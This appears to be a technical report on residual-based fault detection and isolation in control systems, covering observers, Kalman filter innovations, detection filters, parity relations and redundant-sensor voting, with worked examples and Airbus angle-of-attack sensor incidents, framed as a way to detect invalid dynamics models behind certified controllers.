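# Residual-based fault detection and isolation as a precedent for detecting invalid dynamics models

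## What fault detection tests, and why it bears on assumed dynamics

Fault detection and isolation (FDI) is a branch of control engineering that uses measurements from a running machine to decide whether a part is faulty and, if so, which one. Its model-based methods compare the machine with a dynamics model, a set of equations that predict a system's next state and its measurements from its present state and inputs. The state is the set of numbers that determines how the system will move next, such as a pendulum's angle and angular speed, and the inputs are the commands a controller sends. Engineers use the predictions and measurements to compute a residual, a signal that stays near zero while the model holds. Nyberg and Frisk (2020), in *Model Based Diagnosis of Technical Processes*, list aircraft, car emission controls, nuclear and chemical plants, gas turbines and industrial robots among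 the applications, and report that diagnosis can take up more than half of the software that manages a car engine.

Automatic diagnosis became possible only once computers could run alongside a machine, and the first research reports on the model-based kind date from the early 1970s. Beard (1971), in his MIT doctoral thesis *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization*, wanted control systems that restructure themselves after a failure, so he designed a "detection filter" whose residual shows which part failed. Jones (1973) continued this work in the same department in *Failure detection in linear systems*. Isermann (2004), in *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, credits both with a special kind of observer, an algorithm that estimates a system's state by running its model and correcting it with measurements. They tuned the correction so that particular faults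 push the residual in a fixed direction or within a fixed plane. Alan Willsky, also at MIT, then reviewed the existing methods in *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1976). The abstract of the November 1975 NASA version mentions failure-sensitive filters and statistical tests on a filter's prediction errors, with an emphasis on linear systems.

### A guarantee that holds for one set of equations

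Fault detection has a new use in controllers with safety proofs. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) trains neural-network controllers for three benchmark systems and proves that each controller brings its system to the target from any starting state within a certain region. One system is an inverted pendulum, which falls over unless the controller keeps correcting it.

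The proof uses a function V that gives every state a number, roughly as energy does. For each state in a bounded set, a verification program checks that if V is below a fixed level ρ, then the next M states stay inside the set and a weighted combination of V over those steps falls far enough. If every state passes, the states with V below ρ form a certified region, and the pendulum returns to upright from anywhere in it.

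The verifier computes the "next M states" in that check from the assumed equations of motion, not from measurements. If the real pendulum has a heavier rod or a worn bearing, the proof is still mathematically valid, but it describes a different pendulum. Covering a whole region of states at once does not solve this problem. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) counts such coverage as the attraction of reachability methods, which bound where a system can go, and gives perception noise and state-estimation error as examples of the uncertainty that a region can represent. Both are uncertainties about the machine's current state, not about how it moves from that state.

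*Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested how much performance a policy loses when the dynamics differ from the model it was trained on, using a pendulum that balances on a moving cart. The results come from sampled starting states, not a proof. A policy trained on a simplified linear model stabilized 26,583 of 80,979 starts (about 33%) on that model, but only 16,318 (about 20%) on a model of the laboratory apparatus. Changing the equations therefore reduced the number of successes by roughly two fifths. Both sets of equations are models, so the experiment doesn't show how the policy would perform on the physical cart.

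A controller with this kind of certificate therefore needs a check on its equations while it runs, and FDI researchers have worked on such checks for half a century.

### An example small enough to work by hand

The following system has one state, one input and one sensor:

x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k) + 0.1 u(k) + w(k)

y(k) = x(k) + v(k)

Here k counts time steps, x is the state (such as the speed of a small motor), u is the command and y is the sensor reading. The terms w and v are process noise and measurement noise, both small and centered on zero. The controller holds u at 1, so the state settles at 1, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.

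Two things can go wrong with it. In the weak-actuator case, the actuator loses a fraction d of its effect:

x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k) + 0.1 (1 − d) u(k) + w(k)

In the wrong-coefficient case the actuator is fine, but the true coefficient is 0.88 where the model has 0.9:

x(k+1) = 0.88 x(k) + 0.1 u(k) + w(k)

### From residual to diagnosis

FDI proceeds in three steps: residual generation, residual evaluation and isolation.

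For the small system, the simplest way to generate a residual is to predict each measurement from the one before:

r(k+1) = y(k+1) − 0.9 y(k) − 0.1 u(k)

If the model is right, substitution gives r(k+1) = w(k) + v(k+1) − 0.9 v(k). The state and the command cancel, leaving only noise. An observer with a well-chosen correction gives a less noisy residual from the same equations.

Plants have long used alarms that go off when the output y leaves its normal range. Isermann grants that such limit checks are simple and reliable, but they react only after a relatively large change. In a simulation by Nyberg and Frisk, an actuator fault begins at 7 seconds, grows until 12 seconds and then vanishes, while the command moves up and down. The output looks much the same with or without the fault. The residual, however, stays at zero in the fault-free run and departs from zero in the faulty one, because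 subtracting the prediction removes the movement that the command caused.

Residual evaluation is the step of deciding whether a residual indicates a fault. *Chapter 4. FDI Approach* points out that noise, disturbances and model errors keep a real residual from ever being exactly zero. Engineers therefore set a threshold that the residual must exceed before the system raises an alarm. Often they apply the threshold to a statistic computed from the residual, such as its mean over a time window. This is a statistical hypothesis test in which an alarm means rejecting the hypothesis of "no fault". If there is no alarm, the machine may be healthy, or it may have a fault too small for this test to detect.

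The test can raise an alarm when there is no fault (a false alarm) or fail to raise one when there is (a missed detection). Detection delay, the time between the start of a fault and the alarm, also matters because a controller may do damage in the meantime. All three depend on the threshold. *A Dual-Mode Generalized Likelihood Ratio Approach to Self-Reorganizing Digital Flight Control System*, a status report by Bueno, Chow and colleagues on work at MIT in 1975, describes simulations of a detector on a simplified model of the F-8 aircraft. Raising the threshold from 5 to 14 lowered the calculated false-alarm probability from about 8% to about 0.09%, but the detector then found small failures late or not at all. The simulations also produced more false alarms than calculated, even though the detector and the simulated aircraft shared the same equations.

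Isolation is the last step, and it usually needs more than one residual. Nyberg and Frisk give an example from production cars. The engine computer can store a table that gives the air flow into the cylinders for each measured manifold pressure and engine speed. A third sensor measures the air flow directly. If the table and the air-flow sensor disagree widely, the fault could be in any of the three sensors, or it could be a leak between the air-flow sensor and the cylinders. To tell these faults apart, engineers need several residuals, each computed from different signals, so that a given fault affects some residuals but not others. The pattern of residuals that a fault triggers is called its fault signature.

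### Faults, disturbances and noise

Isermann defines a fault as an "unpermitted deviation of at least one characteristic property" from acceptable behavior. A fault can occur in a sensor, in an actuator or in the plant, which is the machine between the two. Sensors develop broken wires, offsets and slow responses. Actuators can have the same electrical faults and can also lose strength. Typical plant faults are leaks, added friction and parts that stick or come loose. Some faults are abrupt, some come and go, and some, called incipient faults, start small and grow slowly.

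Engineers also classify faults by how they enter the equations. An additive fault, such as a sensor offset, adds a term to a signal. A multiplicative fault, such as a change in a machine parameter, multiplies a signal. The weak actuator is multiplicative because it scales u by 1 − d. But when u is fixed at 1, its effect is a constant −0.1d, which an additive offset in the command would also produce. Only a change in the command could distinguish the two. Isermann similarly notes that parameter-estimation methods usually need a varying input.

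Disturbances and noise also affect a machine, but they are not faults. A disturbance is an unknown input that the controller does not command, such as a gust of wind on an aircraft. Noise is also unknown, and Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems*, acknowledge that the distinction is subtle and depends more on the problem than on the signals. In their account, a disturbance has few components but a large effect, so the designer tries to remove it from the residual entirely. Noise may have many components, each with a limited effect, and the designer describes it by a probability distribution or a bound.

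### When nothing has broken

In the small system, the weak actuator adds −0.1d to the residual at every step, and the wrong coefficient adds −0.02 x(k). Both terms are negative while x is positive, and when the command is constant, a suitable d makes them nearly indistinguishable. An engineer who sees the residual drop below zero therefore knows that the data and the model disagree, but not whether a part has failed.

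The coefficient can be wrong for two reasons. If its true value was 0.9 when the engineers built the model and extra friction later lowered it to 0.88, the plant has a fault. If the true value was 0.88 all along and someone estimated it badly, the machine is healthy and the model is in error. Behavior of the healthy system that the model leaves out or gets wrong is called unmodeled dynamics. Once friction has lowered the coefficient, the two cases obey the same equation and give the same residual, and they differ only in their history and in what the designers regard as permitted.

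Timing helps somewhat in distinguishing a bad model from a fault. A residual that was off from the first day suggests a bad model, while one that shifts suddenly later on suggests a fault. But a model error can also appear suddenly. The term −0.02 x(k) is zero when x is zero and grows in size with x, so if a machine has idled near zero, the error will have little effect on the residual until someone runs the machine faster.

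Willsky (1984), in *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems*, describes the standard arrangement: a filter that assumes no change has occurred, a residual, and a decision rule that treats departures from small values as signs of failure. This inference is valid only if the model was right to begin with. Willsky also notes, in discussing filters that each assume a different model, that a filter with the wrong model makes prediction errors for that reason alone. According to Nyberg and Frisk, model accuracy is usually the main limit on how well such a diagnosis system performs. They add that diagnosis needs a better model than control does because it operates in open loop. Model errors show up in the residual, whereas a feedback controller keeps correcting for them.

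Model invalidation is a stricter test, which requires showing that the observed data cannot come from the assumed model together with its stated uncertainty. It fits well with what Sheikhi and colleagues call the behavioral set, which contains all the input and output histories that a system can produce without a fault. Data outside the set contradict the model. For the small system, suppose the designer states that w and v never exceed W and V in size. Then the residual of a correct model never exceeds W + 1.9V in size, and a single larger value shows that the model or at least one of its bounds is wrong. If the noise is Gaussian, no such limit exists, and data can at most make the model very improbable.

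A residual above the limit refutes the model, but a residual within the limit does not confirm it, since noise may hide the error or the machine may not have visited the states where the error shows. This matters for the certified pendulum because its proof relies on the equations throughout its region, including states the pendulum has never been in during operation. A refuted model also does not mean that the pendulum is about to fall, since the proof may have had margin to spare. The size of that margin cannot be determined from the residual alone.

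Early FDI research also aimed to detect changes in the dynamics. Beard dealt with failures of effectors (the actuators), failures of sensors, and changes in the matrices that define the linear model. Beard also warned that the available data may not be enough to tell some of these events apart. But detecting a change in the matrices assumes that they were correct beforehand. Bueno and colleagues listed robustness to model errors as a key unanswered question and planned to test it by designing the detector for one flight condition and simulating the aircraft at another.

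Much later work treats model error as a nuisance to suppress. According to *The Challenge of Advanced Model-Based FDIR Techniques for Aerospace Systems* (Zolghadri, 2013), any robust method is meant to produce residuals that respond to faults but are insensitive to modeling errors and uncertain disturbances. This suits a maintenance crew, who do not want to strip down a healthy actuator because its model uses 0.9 for a parameter whose true value is 0.88. But if a controller's proof assumed 0.9, the error needs to be detected, and a residual designed to ignore it would give no warning.

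## Residuals from observers

One way to compute a residual is to run the model alongside the machine, give both the same commands, and subtract the model's output from the sensor reading. Engineers call this running the model in open loop because no measurement corrects it. Sheikhi and colleagues note that this difference readily serves as a residual, but that many plants, such as those with external disturbances, need a more complex method.

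The first difficulty is that the machine's initial state is not known exactly, so the model's state x̂ starts with an error e = x − x̂. The machine and the model receive the same command, which cancels in the subtraction. Without noise, the error in the small system from the previous section therefore follows e(k+1) = 0.9 e(k). An initial error takes 22 steps to fall below a tenth of its size, and a healthy machine has a nonzero residual until the error has decayed.

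In an unstable plant, the error grows over time. If the coefficient were 1.1, the error would grow by 10% a step and be more than a hundred times larger after 50 steps. The inverted pendulum is unstable. Its controller keeps the real pendulum upright by responding to the real pendulum's state, so the simulated pendulum falls over when given the same commands.

### Feeding the measurements back

An observer cures both problems, because measurements keep correcting its model. The standard form is the Luenberger observer, named after David Luenberger, who developed it in the 1960s:

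x̂(k+1) = A x̂(k) + B u(k) + L r(k)

r(k) = y(k) − C x̂(k)

The matrix A describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, B how the commands enter, and C which combinations of the state the sensors measure. The designer chooses L, the gain, which sets how strongly the residual r corrects the estimate. Now suppose the real plant has faults and noise:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + F f(k) + w(k)

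y(k) = C x(k) + s(k) + v(k)

Here f is the size of an actuator or plant fault, F is the direction in which it pushes the state, and s is a sensor fault. Disturbances and process noise are in w, and measurement noise is v. Subtracting the observer from the plant gives the error equation:

e(k+1) = (A − LC) e(k) + F f(k) + w(k) − L [s(k) + v(k)]

r(k) = C e(k) + s(k) + v(k)

The state and the command cancel out. Old errors now shrink or grow according to A − LC instead of A. If the plant is observable, meaning that the history of inputs and measurements determines the state, the designer can choose L to get any desired decay rate, even for an unstable plant.

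The derivation assumed that the observer's matrices are correct. If the true matrices are A + ΔA and B + ΔB, an extra term ΔA x(k) + ΔB u(k) appears on the right-hand side, in the same place as F f(k). So in any linear plant, not only the small system, a wrong model resembles a fault.

### What the gain does

In the small system, a gain of L = 0.4 gives A − LC = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the error halves at each step. If the actuator loses a fraction d of its effect while the command stays at 1, then, leaving out the noise,

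e(k+1) = 0.5 e(k) − 0.1 d

and the error settles where e = 0.5 e − 0.1 d, which is at −0.2 d. For a general gain the steady error is −0.1 d / (0.1 + L). The table compares four gains. Its last column gives the standard deviation of the residual's noise as a multiple of that of the sensor noise v, assuming that the variance of w is 0.44 times that of v.

| Gain L | Steps for a starting error to fall below a tenth | Steady residual from actuator loss d | Noise in the residual |
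|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open loop) | 22 | −d | 1.82 |
| 0.1 | 11 | −0.5 d | 1.50 |
| 0.4 | 4 | −0.2 d | 1.34 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 d | 1.50 |

One step after the fault, the error is −0.1 d at every gain. With a small gain, the fault's later contributions to the error add up, but with a large gain, the measurements keep correcting the estimate toward the weakened motor's output, so the residual stays small. At L = 0.9, the estimate is 0.9 y(k) + 0.1 u(k), and the residual is the one-step prediction error from the previous section. Sheikhi and colleagues cite a classical result that parity relations, covered in the next section, are equivalent to observers of this kind, whose error vanishes after finitely many steps.

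Averaged over a long enough window, all four residuals separate a constant actuator loss from the noise equally well. In the table, the fault stands out most from the noise at L = 0, but successive values of a low-gain residual are strongly correlated, so averaging them removes less noise. The gain mainly changes how soon the residual settles and how large a fault looks in any one sample.

Changing the gain L also does not help distinguish a fault from a model error. If the true coefficient is 0.88 instead of 0.9, the steady residual is −0.167 at L = 0, −0.033 at L = 0.4 and −0.017 at L = 0.9. An actuator loss of one sixth produces the same three residuals.

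A sensor fault can also leave the residual at the same value. If the speed sensor starts reading too low by d, then with L = 0.4 the residual jumps to −d and shrinks through −0.6 d, −0.4 d and −0.3 d toward −0.2 d, as the observer's estimate moves toward the false reading. Only the first few steps distinguish this from an actuator loss. Van Schalkwyk (1991), in *Control System Failure Monitoring Using Generalized Parity Relations*, illustrates the same ambiguity with a vehicle whose speed should change by force times time divided by mass. A failed speed sensor and a failed actuator both make the residual nonzero.

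Estimation and detection need different gains. Beard argued that a filter designed to estimate the state well would detect faults well only by coincidence, because an estimator suppresses all errors as far as possible, while a detector should make certain errors easy to see.

*State Observers with Prescribed Output Error Bounds* (Kant, 2026) adds resets to a Luenberger observer to limit its residual, since large residuals may degrade a controller that relies on the estimates. A high gain would also shrink the residual, but it makes the observer more sensitive to measurement noise. With resets, the estimate jumps whenever the residual reaches a chosen bound δ, so that the residual shrinks by a fixed factor. Kant proves that, without measurement noise, the residual never exceeds δ under any bounded disturbance, even if the designer does not know how large the disturbance can be. In simulation,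 an ordinary observer with the same gain exceeded the bound.

This would defeat a simple fault detector, since the residual could never reach an alarm threshold above δ. The resets would be the evidence of a fault instead. Suppose the estimate in the small system with L = 0.4 jumps to the measured value whenever the residual reaches 0.1. An actuator loss of 80% then causes a reset every second step, while a healthy motor with noise well below 0.1 causes none.

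### The innovations of a Kalman filter

The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, has the same form as the Luenberger observer. It calculates the gain L from the covariances of the noise terms w and v to make the estimation error as small as possible on average. Its residual is called the innovation because it contains only what could not be predicted from the earlier measurements.

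If P is the covariance of the prediction error and R that of the measurement noise, the innovation has covariance

S = C P Cᵀ + R

and the gain is L = A P Cᵀ S⁻¹. In the small system, with the variance of w at 0.44 R as in the table, P works out at 0.8 R. This gives S = 1.8 R and L = 0.9 × 0.8 / 1.8 = 0.4, the gain used so far.

The innovation covariance S gives a scale for judging the residual. Suppose the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, which gives the innovations a standard deviation of about 0.067. If an actuator loses half its effect, the mean innovation shifts to −0.1. That is only 1.5 standard deviations from zero, and a healthy motor would often produce an innovation that large by chance.

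While the model holds, the innovations are also white, meaning that each one is uncorrelated with all the others. The standard deviation of their average therefore falls with the square root of their number. Over 25 steps it falls to about 0.013, so a shift of 0.1 is more than seven standard deviations. The one-step residual at L = 0.9 is not white, because its neighboring values have a correlation of −0.4 under the same noise. The later discussion of thresholds covers tests that use whiteness.

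A fault changes these statistics. *Fault detection by adaptive nonlinear filtering* (Krishnan, 1981) describes how the Kalman filter fails to track a fault that develops at a random time, so large errors build up in the estimate and the innovations stop being white. But this change does not show where the fault is. *Sensor/actuator fault diagnosis based on statistical analysis of innovation sequence* (Hajiyev and Caliskan) reports that, in aircraft, the statistics of an ordinary Kalman filter change whether the fault is in a sensor or an actuator.

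The innovations can also change when the equations of motion are correct. If w is twice as strong as the designer assumed, 0.4 is no longer the optimal gain and the innovations become correlated. Innovations that aren't white may therefore result from an error in the noise description rather than in the equations, as may a residual that exceeds its noise bounds.

### The detection filter

Beard's detection filter is a Luenberger observer whose gain L makes the direction of the residual indicate the fault. The filter needs several sensors so that the residual is a vector.

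Two sensors are enough to show how this works. Let the motor drive a carriage whose position p grows by 0.1 x at each step, and let the sensors measure both speed and position. The residual then has a speed part and a position part. Suppose the designer corrects each estimate only with its own measurement, using gains of 0.4 for speed and 0.5 for position. The two errors then obey

e_x(k+1) = 0.5 e_x(k) − 0.1 d

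e_p(k+1) = 0.5 e_p(k) + 0.1 e_x(k)

An actuator loss first appears only in the speed part of the residual and then spreads to the position part, which settles at −0.04 d, so the residual changes direction. If the designer also corrects the position estimate with 0.1 times the speed residual, the term that carries the speed error into the position error cancels, leaving e_p(k+1) = 0.5 e_p(k). A weak actuator then affects only the speed part, however its loss varies with time.

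For a general plant, a fault that pushes the state in direction F causes errors along F, (A − LC)F, (A − LC)²F and so on. The designer needs a gain L that makes all of these errors appear along a single line in the residual. Beard proved that if the plant is observable, such a gain exists for any one fault direction, and the designer can still set the decay rates almost freely. A sensor fault enters the residual directly and also enters the error equation through L, so its residual generally lies in a plane rather than along a line.

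The designer needs to know the direction of a fault but not how it develops over time. According to Van Schalkwyk, only the detection filter and generalized parity relations work for both sensors and actuators without a list of failure modes.

Separating several faults with one filter requires two further conditions. The first is output separability, which requires the vectors CF₁, CF₂ and so on, one for each fault, to be linearly independent. The number of separable faults is therefore at most the number of independent sensors. On the carriage, a weak actuator can be separated from a slipping wheel, because the actuator fault disturbs the speed equation and the slip disturbs the position equation. It cannot be separated from added friction, which also disturbs the speed equation.

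The second condition is that a single gain must fix all the directions and still leave the error dynamics under the designer's control. Beard called this mutual detectability and illustrated it with pairs of faults in a plant with three states. For one pair, the designer could choose all three decay rates. For another, fixing both directions forced one part of the error to grow as e²ᵗ, which makes the filter useless. For a third, one part of the error had to decay as e⁻²ᵗ, so the filter still worked, but the designer could not speed up that decay. When a set of faults fails the condition, the designer can divide the faults among several filters. Massoumnia, Verghese and Willsky later recast the problem in geometric terms in *Failure Detection and Identification in Linear Time-Invariant Systems* and derived conditions under which a suitable linear filter exists.

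Beard also worked out how a changed model affects the residual when the sensors measure the full state. An error in one entry of A pushes the residual in the direction of that entry's row, and so does an error in the same row of B. But the residual's size over time follows a smoothed version of a state variable for an error in A, and of a command for an error in B. Switching the motor off while it is still turning therefore separates the two cases that looked alike at constant command. A weak actuator then adds nothing more to the error, but a wrong coefficient keeps adding −0.02 x(k) until the motor stops.

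Some changes leave no lasting trace in any residual. Beard showed that if A, B and C change together in a way that amounts to choosing new coordinates for the state, the change appears in the inputs and outputs only as a transient, if at all. In the small system, suppose the actuator becomes twice as strong and the sensor starts to read half the true speed. The reading y still follows y(k+1) = 0.9 y(k) + 0.1 u(k), so the residual returns to zero while the motor runs at twice the measured speed. This is dangerous for a controller whose certified region is a set of true states, and only an independent measurement could expose it.

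According to Chen (1995), in *Robust Residual Generation for Model-Based Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems*, the main weakness of the detection filter is that its design ignores disturbances and modeling errors, which can turn the residual in the wrong direction. Chen combined the filter with an unknown-input observer to remove some of them. A later section covers this approach.

### Nonlinear plants

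For a linear plant, A x − A x̂ equals A e at every state x, so the error equation does not depend on the state. For a nonlinear plant x(k+1) = g(x(k), u(k)), the difference g(x, u) − g(x̂, u) depends on the state as well as on the error. The same fault can then give different residuals at different operating points, and an observer that converges from a small initial error may not converge from a large one.

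A common remedy is to linearize the plant around an operating point and use a linear filter. Sheikhi and colleagues count the neglected nonlinearity as model mismatch, alongside noise and unmodeled dynamics. A machine that moves far from the operating point then produces a residual even when it has no fault.

For some nonlinear plants, a linear filter can track a function of the plant's state with an error that obeys a linear equation exactly. Venkateswaran and Kravaris (2025), in *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation*, feed the plant's measurements into a linear filter with internal state z and look for a function T(x) of the plant's state that makes the error z − T(x) behave this way. For detection alone, such a filter exists only if some fixed linear combination of the measurements and their time derivatives is zero whenever the plant is healthy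 and undisturbed. The filter itself doesn't have to differentiate the noisy measurements.

Venkateswaran and Kravaris also design the filter so that its output estimates the fault's size. This requires meeting a stricter condition and knowing the fault's shape, such as a step or a ramp, in advance. The designer can choose the decay rates freely for a step, but the plant restricts the choice for a ramp. They tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor with a heat-producing reaction, where it detected, isolated and estimated faults in the cooling system and in a sensor.

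A linear residual generator can exist without testing the right equation. For a pendulum with sensors for angle and angular speed, the rate of change of the angle minus the angular speed is always zero, so the condition for detection holds. But this relation checks only whether the two sensors agree, and it would still hold with a heavier rod or a worn bearing. Gravity enters the equation for angular acceleration through the sine of the angle, which no fixed linear combination of the two measurements and their derivatives can reproduce. If the engineer computes the sine of the measured angle and supplies it to the filter along with the commanded torque, the filter can test a second linear relation, which equates the angular acceleration with the effects of gravity, friction and the motor. This relation does respond to changes in the rod and the bearing.

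## Parity relations and voting among redundant sensors

The simplest residuals need no equations of motion. When several sensors measure the same quantity, which engineers call hardware redundancy, a computer can subtract their readings from one another. A difference much larger than the sensor noise means that at least one sensor is wrong. Chow (1980), in *Failure Detection System Design Methodology*, describes the residuals of a voting system as differences between pairs of like sensors.

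Suppose the true value is 10 and three sensors read 10.1, 9.9 and 25. Their average is 15, which is badly wrong. Mid-value selection uses the middle reading instead, here 10.1. However far the third sensor strays, the output stays between the two healthy readings. This method needs no threshold, but it doesn't identify the faulty sensor.

In majority voting among three sensors, the computer excludes one if it differs from both others by more than a set tolerance while those two agree within it. *Analytical Sensor Redundancy Assessment* (Mulcare, Downing and Smith, 1988), a Lockheed study for the US aviation authority, describes a voter that selects a median reading and compares every sensor with it. Because healthy sensors also differ a little, the voter excludes a sensor only when the difference exceeds a set size and lasts longer than a set time.

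With only two sensors, voting cannot identify the faulty one. If one reads 10 and the other 25, at least one is wrong, but either could be right. The Boeing 737 shows pilots a message when its left and right altitude values differ by more than 200 feet for at least 5 seconds, according to Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)*. Pilots cannot know from the message alone which value to trust. Mulcare and colleagues point out that when only two sensors remain and they disagree, a conventional flight control system discards both.

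### The parity vector

Geometry shows what voting can and cannot resolve. Write the three readings as a vector

y = H x + e

where x is the true value, H is the measurement matrix (here a column of three ones) and e holds the three sensor errors. Now choose a matrix V whose rows are orthogonal to H, so that V H = 0. The parity vector is

p = V y = V e

The unknown true value cancels, leaving only the errors. According to *Parity Functions as Universal Residual Generators and Tool for Fault Detectability Analysis* (Nyberg, 1997), James Potter and M. C. Suman introduced this construction in 1977, during a period of research on aircraft control and navigation.

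For three sensors, V has two rows, and one choice gives

p₁ = 0.816 y₁ − 0.408 y₂ − 0.408 y₃

p₂ = 0.707 y₂ − 0.707 y₃

The squared length of p equals the sum of the squared deviations of the readings from their mean, so a threshold on the length limits how far the readings can spread before they exceed it. The direction of p identifies the faulty sensor. An error of size b gives p = b × (0.816, 0) if it is on sensor 1 alone, b × (−0.408, 0.707) if on sensor 2, and b × (−0.408, −0.707) if on sensor 3. These three vectors have equal lengths and point 120 degrees apart. Noise shifts the direction of p, but a large error on one sensor is still easy to attribute.

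The three vectors also add up to zero, so an error of b on both sensors 1 and 2 produces the same parity vector as an error of −b on sensor 3. For example, if the sensors read 4, 4 and 10, the true value could be 4, with sensor 3 reading 6 too high, or 10, with the other two reading 6 too low. The parity vector is the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only these readings can tell them apart. Majority voting excludes sensor 3 in either case, even though it is the only healthy sensor in the second.

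The assumption is sensible when sensors fail independently. If each fails on one flight in 10,000, a given pair fails together on one flight in 100 million, and the two must also be wrong by the same amount to outvote the third. This calculation does not hold when a single cause, called a common cause, affects several sensors at once. A fourth sensor helps only partly, since equal errors on two of the four produce a tie. However many sensors there are, the parity vector is zero if they all have the same error.

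The sensors need not all measure the same quantity. Any set with more independent measurements than unknowns has a matrix V that cancels the unknowns. Measuring rotation about three axes with triplicated sensors takes nine gyroscopes, but five gyroscopes at different angles already give two parity relations. If no three of their measuring axes lie in one plane, each single fault again has its own direction.

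### Two frozen sensors that agreed

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, during a check flight at the end of a lease, killing all seven people on board. According to *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, two of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack sensors stopped moving in level flight and stayed in the same position until the end of the flight. The angle of attack is the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air, and a wing stalls when this angle becomes too large.

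The BEA's final report, quoted in Albright (2016), traces the fault to a rinse with fresh water three days earlier. The workers had not protected the sensors, so water entered sensors 1 and 2 and froze during the cruise. The sensors stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees within about two minutes of each other. Both values were correct for cruising flight, so at first there was no error to detect. The monitoring system gave no warning because the sensors had stuck almost simultaneously and at nearly the same angle.

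The crew later slowed the aircraft to check its automatic protections against stalling, which depend on the angle of attack. The protections never activated. The minimum speeds on the pilots' displays were also too low and fell further as the aircraft slowed. Sensor 3 was working, and the stall warning sounded at close to the correct angle, but the crew lost control during the recovery. Besides the frozen sensors, two other factors also contributed to the accident. The crew had improvised the check at about 3,000 feet, whereas Airbus specified 14,000 feet, and nobody corrected the stabilizer after the automatic trim had moved it fully nose-up.

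In a similar failure in 2014, sensors 1 and 2 on an Airbus A321, a longer version of the A320, froze at about 4.5 degrees as it climbed out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. According to the German investigators' *Interim Report* (BFU, 2015), the flight computers compare each of the three angles with their mean and reject any that deviates too far. They use only sensors 1 and 2 for further calculations unless they have rejected one of them. If two sensors agree and the third differs, the third is twice as far from the mean as the others, so it reaches the threshold first. A healthy sensor 3 therefore cannot correct the other two, whether or not the computers have rejected it.

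In the A321, the protection activated wrongly. The angle that triggers it falls as the Mach number rises, and it had dropped below the frozen value by the time the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot. The computers immediately pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. About a minute after the autopilot was disengaged, the computers rejected sensor 3, and the maintenance display listed it as failed. The crew switched off that sensor's data unit, but this changed nothing. Technicians on the ground then studied the transmitted angles and suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. Nearly an hour after the dive, the crew switched off the data unit of sensor 2. The protection deactivated, and the aircraft landed safely.

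An even worse case for voting had already occurred on an Airbus A330, when all its angle-of-attack sensors became blocked during a climb. EASA (2012), the European aviation regulator, issued an emergency directive afterward. It suspected the conic plates fitted to all of the sensors. A later EASA research project, NADIR, set out tests for monitors meant to detect simultaneous faults in such sensors without raising false alarms.

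One comparison on the Perpignan aircraft exposed the fault. In steady flight, lift must balance weight, and lift depends on airspeed and angle of attack. One computer used this relation to estimate the aircraft's weight, while another subtracted the fuel burned from the takeoff weight. With the angle-of-attack reading frozen and the flap setting unchanged, the first estimate falls with the square of the airspeed, so flying 10% slower makes the aircraft seem 19% lighter. The two estimates diverged and a message to check the weight appeared, but nobody noticed it. FlyByWire Simulations' *MCDU Messages* gives a threshold of 7 tonnes for a similar message on a simulated A320. Even a crew that noticed the message might have suspected the takeoff weight, since an error there would have produced the same message.

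### Relations across time

The weight check is an example of analytical redundancy, in which physics links different measured quantities so that we can use one to check another. Such a relation can also link measurements taken at different times. Chow and Willsky (1984), in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, used relations across time to extend the parity vector to dynamic systems. They also looked for the relations least affected by model error, a topic covered in the next section.

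The running example has only one sensor, but two successive readings depend on the same unknown state:

y(k) = x(k) + v(k)

y(k+1) = 0.9 x(k) + 0.1 u(k) + w(k) + v(k+1)

Apart from the known command, this is a static problem with two measurements and one unknown. The measurement matrix is now the column (1, 0.9), and the row (−0.9, 1) is orthogonal to it. Subtracting 0.1 u(k) from the second reading and multiplying by that row gives

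p(k+1) = y(k+1) − 0.9 y(k) − 0.1 u(k)

This is the one-step residual from the beginning of the report. The dynamics model has taken the place of the second sensor.

For a general linear plant, the designer stacks N successive measurements into a long vector Y and the commands into a vector U. Without faults or noise,

Y = O x + G U

where x is the state at the start of the window. The matrix O consists of the blocks C, CA, CA² and so on, and G describes how earlier commands affect later measurements. A matrix W with W O = 0 then gives the residual W (Y − G U), in which neither the initial state nor the commands appear. With m sensors and n state variables, an observable plant has mN − n independent parity relations, so even a single sensor provides some once the window is long enough.

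A short window reacts quickly, but a fault has little time to affect the state before the window ends. In the running example, the designer can compare readings that are n steps apart:

y(k+n) − 0.9ⁿ y(k) − (the modeled effect of the commands in between)

The table shows how a longer span changes the residual when an actuator under constant command loses a fraction d of its effect. As in the previous section, noise is given in multiples of the sensor noise, and the process noise variance is 0.44 times the sensor noise variance.

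| Steps between the two readings | Steady residual from actuator loss d | Noise in the residual | Fault size divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 d | 1.50 | 0.07 d |
| 5 | −0.41 d | 1.69 | 0.24 d |
| 10 | −0.65 d | 1.78 | 0.37 d |
| 20 | −0.88 d | 1.82 | 0.48 d |

Lengthening the span from one step to ten makes the fault's effect on the residual 6.5 times as large, while the noise grows by less than a fifth. A longer span also adds delay, because the fault reaches its full effect only when the whole span lies after its onset. As the span grows further, the factor 0.9ⁿ approaches zero and the relation approaches the open-loop difference between plant and model. Like changing an observer's gain, lengthening the span does not help distinguish a fault from a bad model.

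Fast sampling makes faults harder to detect over short windows. If the engineer samples the motor ten times as often, its speed barely changes between neighboring readings, but each reading has as much sensor noise as before. The ratio of fault to noise in a one-step residual then falls by a factor of about nine.

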